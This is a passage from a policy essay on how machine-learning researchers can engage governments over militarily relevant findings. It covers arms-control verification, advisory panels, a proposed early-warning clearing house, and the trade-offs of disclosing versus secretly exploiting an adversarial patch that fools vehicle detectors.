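Simmons-Edler and colleagues think researchers should join the debate partly to protect their own freedom. Armies can easily adapt civilian AI, so governments have a reason to control it. Officials who can't tell how much a new method matters may restrict it to be safe, for example by banning publication or limiting researchers' travel. The United States already controls exports of AI chips, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect similar rules for software.

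The Commerce Department's sudden restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026 fits this prediction fairly well. But better-informed officials won't necessarily impose fewer restrictions. If the patch group convinces a ministry that its pattern works outdoors, the ministry has more reason to keep the pattern secret. The physicists who explained fission to their governments soon lost control over what they could publish. Expert advice should make restrictions more accurate, which is useful even if it doesn't make them rarer.

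Simmons-Edler and colleagues also propose a better definition. They want extra oversight of military systems that can't work without machine learning that brings particular risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar surroundings, if that machine learning contributes to targeting or the use of force, even by advising a commander. The rule wouldn't cover the truck patch, which isn't a weapon, but it would cover an army's detector if the army used it to choose targets. The army would then have to show how the detector behaves in conditions it wasn't trained for, and published attacks would help it do that. Stricter rules for weapons could therefore strengthen the case for publishing the patch paper.

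*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) goes further and argues that researchers should help lead work on international agreements. Its main argument is about verification. A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a device that measured neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI models. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept, let alone two hostile governments.

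Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US Department of Energy laboratory, acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of the bomb. AI doesn't need large, visible factories, and it can change faster than diplomats negotiate. Nuclear arms control has itself weakened, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

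Their argument shows that negotiators need researchers to build verification tools, but it gives much less reason to think that researchers would be good at leading the diplomacy. Still, unlike publication review, arms control could reduce the harm from a paper without anyone having to withhold it. For example, if armies agreed not to let a detector choose targets without a person checking, a paper on fooling detectors would do less harm.

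Boulanin and colleagues argue that governments have to be involved because caution is a collective action problem. Everyone would benefit if all researchers and companies were careful, but each gains by being first. They also claim that responsible habits could prevent or reduce most of the risks. This may be too optimistic, because much of the evidence consists of companies' own statements that they detected or quickly stopped many kinds of misuse, which outsiders can't check. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on those statements.

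Some researchers will refuse on principle to advise governments. Advice that helps an army protect its detectors from adversarial patches also helps it find trucks to destroy, so there is no clear line between security advice and weapons work. If most opponents of military AI stay away, the researchers who advise governments will be more comfortable with military AI than the field as a whole.

### Which channels have changed a decision?

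The usual way to give officials technical knowledge is to lend them a scientist. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, normally for a year, and later began placing them in federal agencies too. Officials can also spend some months in a laboratory, after which they know whom to call about a worrying result. Seraphin and Miles recommend more of these exchanges but don't measure what exchanges have achieved. When a fellow leaves, the office also loses that person's contacts.

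A government AI institute keeps such people on its permanent staff. At a private meeting, representatives of large AI companies told Boulanin and colleagues that they preferred to share sensitive details only with one another and with government bodies such as these institutes, which could offer a formal way to report problems. But the institutes mostly deal with large companies' models, so a university group with a printed pattern might not find anyone there whose job is to read its paper.

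Conferences bring many researchers and policymakers together for a short time. In March 2026, a two-day event in Washington, Technical Innovations for AI Policy, drew more than 200 officials, researchers and engineers. Attendees can make contacts at such events, but they don't make decisions there about particular papers.

Some experts instead write long summaries of the evidence for governments. The best-known is the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, whose 96 authors included a panel nominated by 30 countries and several international organisations. Officials could learn from a summary like this how often attacks carry over from one detector to another. Writing one takes too long to help with a paper due in ten weeks.

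Advisory panels have the best record of changing decisions. The American biosecurity board reversed its own advice on the bird flu papers in 2012 after hearing more evidence. Seraphin and Miles describe a later case involving the same board. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function studies after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, though none of the accidents had involved such research. The government asked the board for recommendations and asked the National Research Council to hold two public symposia.

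Scientists at the symposia pointed out that the term "gain-of-function" was far too broad. The pause had stopped work on how well vaccines protect against mutated seasonal flu, although officials hadn't meant to affect naturally occurring viruses. The board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The government set up a multi-agency review for that part and lifted the pause in 2017.

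A list of military AI topics could easily be too broad in the same way, and machine learning researchers would quickly notice. But the virologists needed three years to correct the rule. The symposia and the board were both working during that time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

Seraphin and Miles cite exports of the F-35 fighter as a success. Eight countries signed an agreement on how to develop the aircraft together, and a steering board brings engineers, pilots and policy officials from the partners into one programme. When a customer wants a change, the board can consider the engineering, the military need and the export rules together. Norway got a parachute for landing on icy runways, and Israel added its own electronic warfare equipment. According to the essay, export versions are easier to see on radar because Pentagon officials feared the spread of stealth technology.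 Researchers do something similar when they release a less capable version of a program.

The F-35 programme is a weak model for reviewing papers because its partners had paid for a product they all wanted and could keep its design secret among themselves. Machine learning researchers mostly want strangers to read their work. Seraphin and Miles, who work for an institute run by a defence industry association, say they chose their two cases because the effect of dialogue was so clear in them. The cases can therefore show that dialogue sometimes matters, but not how often it does.

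With Australia's export law, as with the gain-of-function pause, the government acted first and scientists got the rule changed later. None of these cases involved a channel that helped officials make the right decision about an AI paper before its release.

### An early warning before publication

Researchers and policymakers might work together through a clearing house, which would receive reports of dangerous findings in confidence and pass them to people who can prepare a defence. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee propose one for the United States in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a 2024 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. Finders, such as company staff or independent researchers, would report what they discover a model can do. A coordinator would sort the reports, and defenders, who may be government agencies or companies, would act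 on them.

The memo gives the example of an AI company that finds its new model can break into simulated computer networks without help. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the agency responsible for protecting power stations and other critical infrastructure. The agency confirms that the model finds real weaknesses in some old systems, then hires the company to search those systems regularly so that their owners can fix the weaknesses. Ideally, all this happens before the public hears about the model.

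The coordinator would cost about $8 million a year and handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. A narrow conference review that restricted about 14 releases a year could report all of them to the coordinator without overwhelming it. The main risk of overload comes from companies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), the longer study behind the memo, warns that if the law doesn't clearly define what to report, companies may report too much to avoid liability, or too little if they doubt the law will protect them.

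The reporting system would suit the truck patch poorly. The memo suggests compulsory reports only for models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A graphics card that does 100 trillion calculations a second would do about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ in the two days it takes to design a new pattern, which is about one six-millionth of that threshold. The patch group could still report voluntarily, but the proposed working groups cover chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, manipulation, and loss of control over AI. None of them covers camouflage, so the report would go to a national AI institute until someone found a more suitable group to handle it.

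*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* includes another example, closer to ordinary research, in which volunteers keep improving a free program for designing biological molecules until it gives real help to someone designing a pathogen. Since no single version is the dangerous one, the coordinator would track the improvements and give governments time to develop countermeasures. This might partly solve the problem of risks that build up in small steps, which reviewers can't solve by reading one paper at a time.

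The memo built on reporting rules in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Cybersecurity already has working ways to share warnings, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, government and industry have no established way to share information about biological risks from AI. There doesn't seem to be a clearing house for AI papers with military uses either.

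### What if the government prefers to use the attack?

The hardest problem with warning a government early is that the government may not want the weakness fixed. If researchers tell their defence ministry that a printed pattern hides trucks from a common detector, the ministry can warn the detector's developers, or it can keep the finding secret and use the pattern on its own trucks. In trying to improve security, the researchers would then have given an army an attack before anyone could defend against it.

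The United States has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known, it notifies an office at the NSA. Representatives of intelligence, defence and civilian departments then decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for use in spying and attacks. Under rules the White House published in 2017, they consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, whether the maker can fix it, and how useful it is to the government. The rules favour disclosure in most cases and call for a yearly review of any flaw kept secret, but agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can prevent disclosure.

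Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling Microsoft, until it lost control of the attack code. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group of hackers published the code in April. In May someone used the code in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain and computers in about 150 countries. Many of the victims hadn't installed the fix, and they would have had far longer to do so if the NSA had told Microsoft earlier.

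A government has even more reason to keep quiet about a flaw in a military detector. A simple calculation shows why. Let $G$ be what the government expects to gain over two years by using the attack in secret, $L$ the loss to its own side if an enemy discovers the same attack, and $p$ the probability of that discovery. Secrecy looks attractive when

$$G > p \times L$$

Suppose $G$ is 5 and $L$ is 20, in the same invented units, and $p$ is 0.3. The expected loss is 6, so the government should disclose the flaw. But the army can quietly retrain its own detector. It couldn't quietly fix a flaw in Windows, because a fix sent to millions of computers soon becomes public. If only civilian users remain exposed, $L$ might fall to 8. The expected loss is then 2.4, and keeping the flaw secret looks better. Civilian users, such as a border rescue service that relies on the same public detector, then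 get no warning.

Adversarial examples have no complete fix, so an official can argue that disclosure would achieve little. The American procedure is also a poor fit for this research because it deals with flaws in particular products, whereas a method for making adversarial patches may work on a whole class of models. A version for AI would need rules on whom to warn when the affected models have no single maker.

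### Safeguards against exploitation

The authors can publish, unlike an agency that found a flaw itself, and this is their best protection. They could tell the government about the patch and announce at the same time that the paper will appear in three months, whatever the government decides. In the example, the government might still prefer to say nothing until then. But three months is an eighth of two years, so if the risk is spread evenly over the two years, the expected loss to civilian users falls from 2.4 to 0.3. Setting a date only works if the authors remain free to publish on it, and a grant condition or secrecy agreement might prevent that.

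Researchers should also warn the detector's developers no later than they warn the government. The developers can then start retraining at once, and an official who knows this has less to gain from silence. However, the developers of a public detector may not know who has built it into a weapon. If the detector belongs to a company that supplies a hostile army, warning the company could also alert that army.

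A standards institute or a purely defensive agency would be a better choice to receive the report than an agency that attacks foreign computers, which has an obvious conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists memo also allows for a coordinator outside government, perhaps at MITRE, a non-profit, or at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Both have the right experience, but they also run research centres that the US Defense Department funds, so researchers who don't trust the military may not find them independent enough. Those researchers would trust a scientific society more, though it would have to hire people who understand weapons.

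Authors can also send less detail. A report that the detector missed a truck in seven frames out of ten is enough for a warning, while the printable pattern that caused the misses is mainly useful for an attack or a careful test. Withholding the pattern slows down a small ministry more than a large one, which can design its own once it knows the idea works.

Finally, a clearing house could publish how many reports it received, how many it passed to developers and how many it held back for more than a year. From these figures, the public could tell whether it was mostly protecting people or collecting attacks. However, the clearing house would have to supply the figures itself, and a government secretly using a report would have a strong reason to leave it out. An inspector with a security clearance could check the records, but the public would then have to trust the inspector.

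### Capture, secrecy and foreign co-authors

People who advise on publication can end up favouring whoever pays them. The memo considers placing the coordinator in the US Department of Homeland Security, partly because the department's advisory committees can meet in private and don't have to represent the whole industry. These rules make it easier to discuss a dangerous finding, but they also make it harder for outsiders to notice if a few companies are steering the discussion towards their rivals' products.

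Funding can influence which topics advisers consider as well as what they advise. Boulanin and colleagues report an estimate that charitable funders spent $110 million to $130 million in 2024 on speculative catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They also report that critics accuse these funders of drawing attention away from present harm. A panel funded by one such donor might overlook the truck patch, while one funded by an arms company might approve it too easily. Fixed terms, mixed funding and a public list of members' interests would help, but they wouldn't help much with an adviser who hopes for a job at the ministry afterwards unless the rules also imposed a waiting period.

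Secrecy also makes expert review difficult. Experts without a security clearance can't learn which detectors are in service, and those with one may know but may not be allowed to use that knowledge in a review. Boulanin and colleagues describe the same problem in the testing of AI models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that a university group that starts working under military secrecy rules may no longer be able to publish freely or work with foreign colleagues.

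Officials could test the patch on a secret detector themselves and tell the panel only whether it should be concerned. Its members wouldn't need clearances, but they couldn't check the answer, and an official who wanted to use the attack later could exaggerate the danger to get the paper delayed. The panel should therefore treat a warning without reasons as grounds for a short delay at most.

A research group with members from several countries first has to decide which governments to tell. Suppose two of the four patch researchers are American, one is German and one is Chinese. If they notify only the US government, the German and Chinese researchers will have helped give a foreign army an advantage over their own. If they notify all three governments, three armies will have the attack before the public does.

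National law can make a neutral choice impossible. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their network products to the government within 48 hours. That November, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component of much software, and followed ordinary coordinated disclosure by telling the volunteers who maintain it. In December, according to Chinese media, the industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't told the ministry promptly. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rule might help the Chinese government stockpile flaws for later attacks.

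The patch group could avoid some of this by agreeing at the start whom to warn and in what order. It would probably be safest to warn the detector's developers first, then a non-government coordinator, and then the public on a fixed date, without giving any army the pattern early. Every co-author would have to check whether their country's law allows this. If one of them has a legal duty to report, the others should assume that at least one government will know before the paper appears, and the group should set an early date for telling the public.
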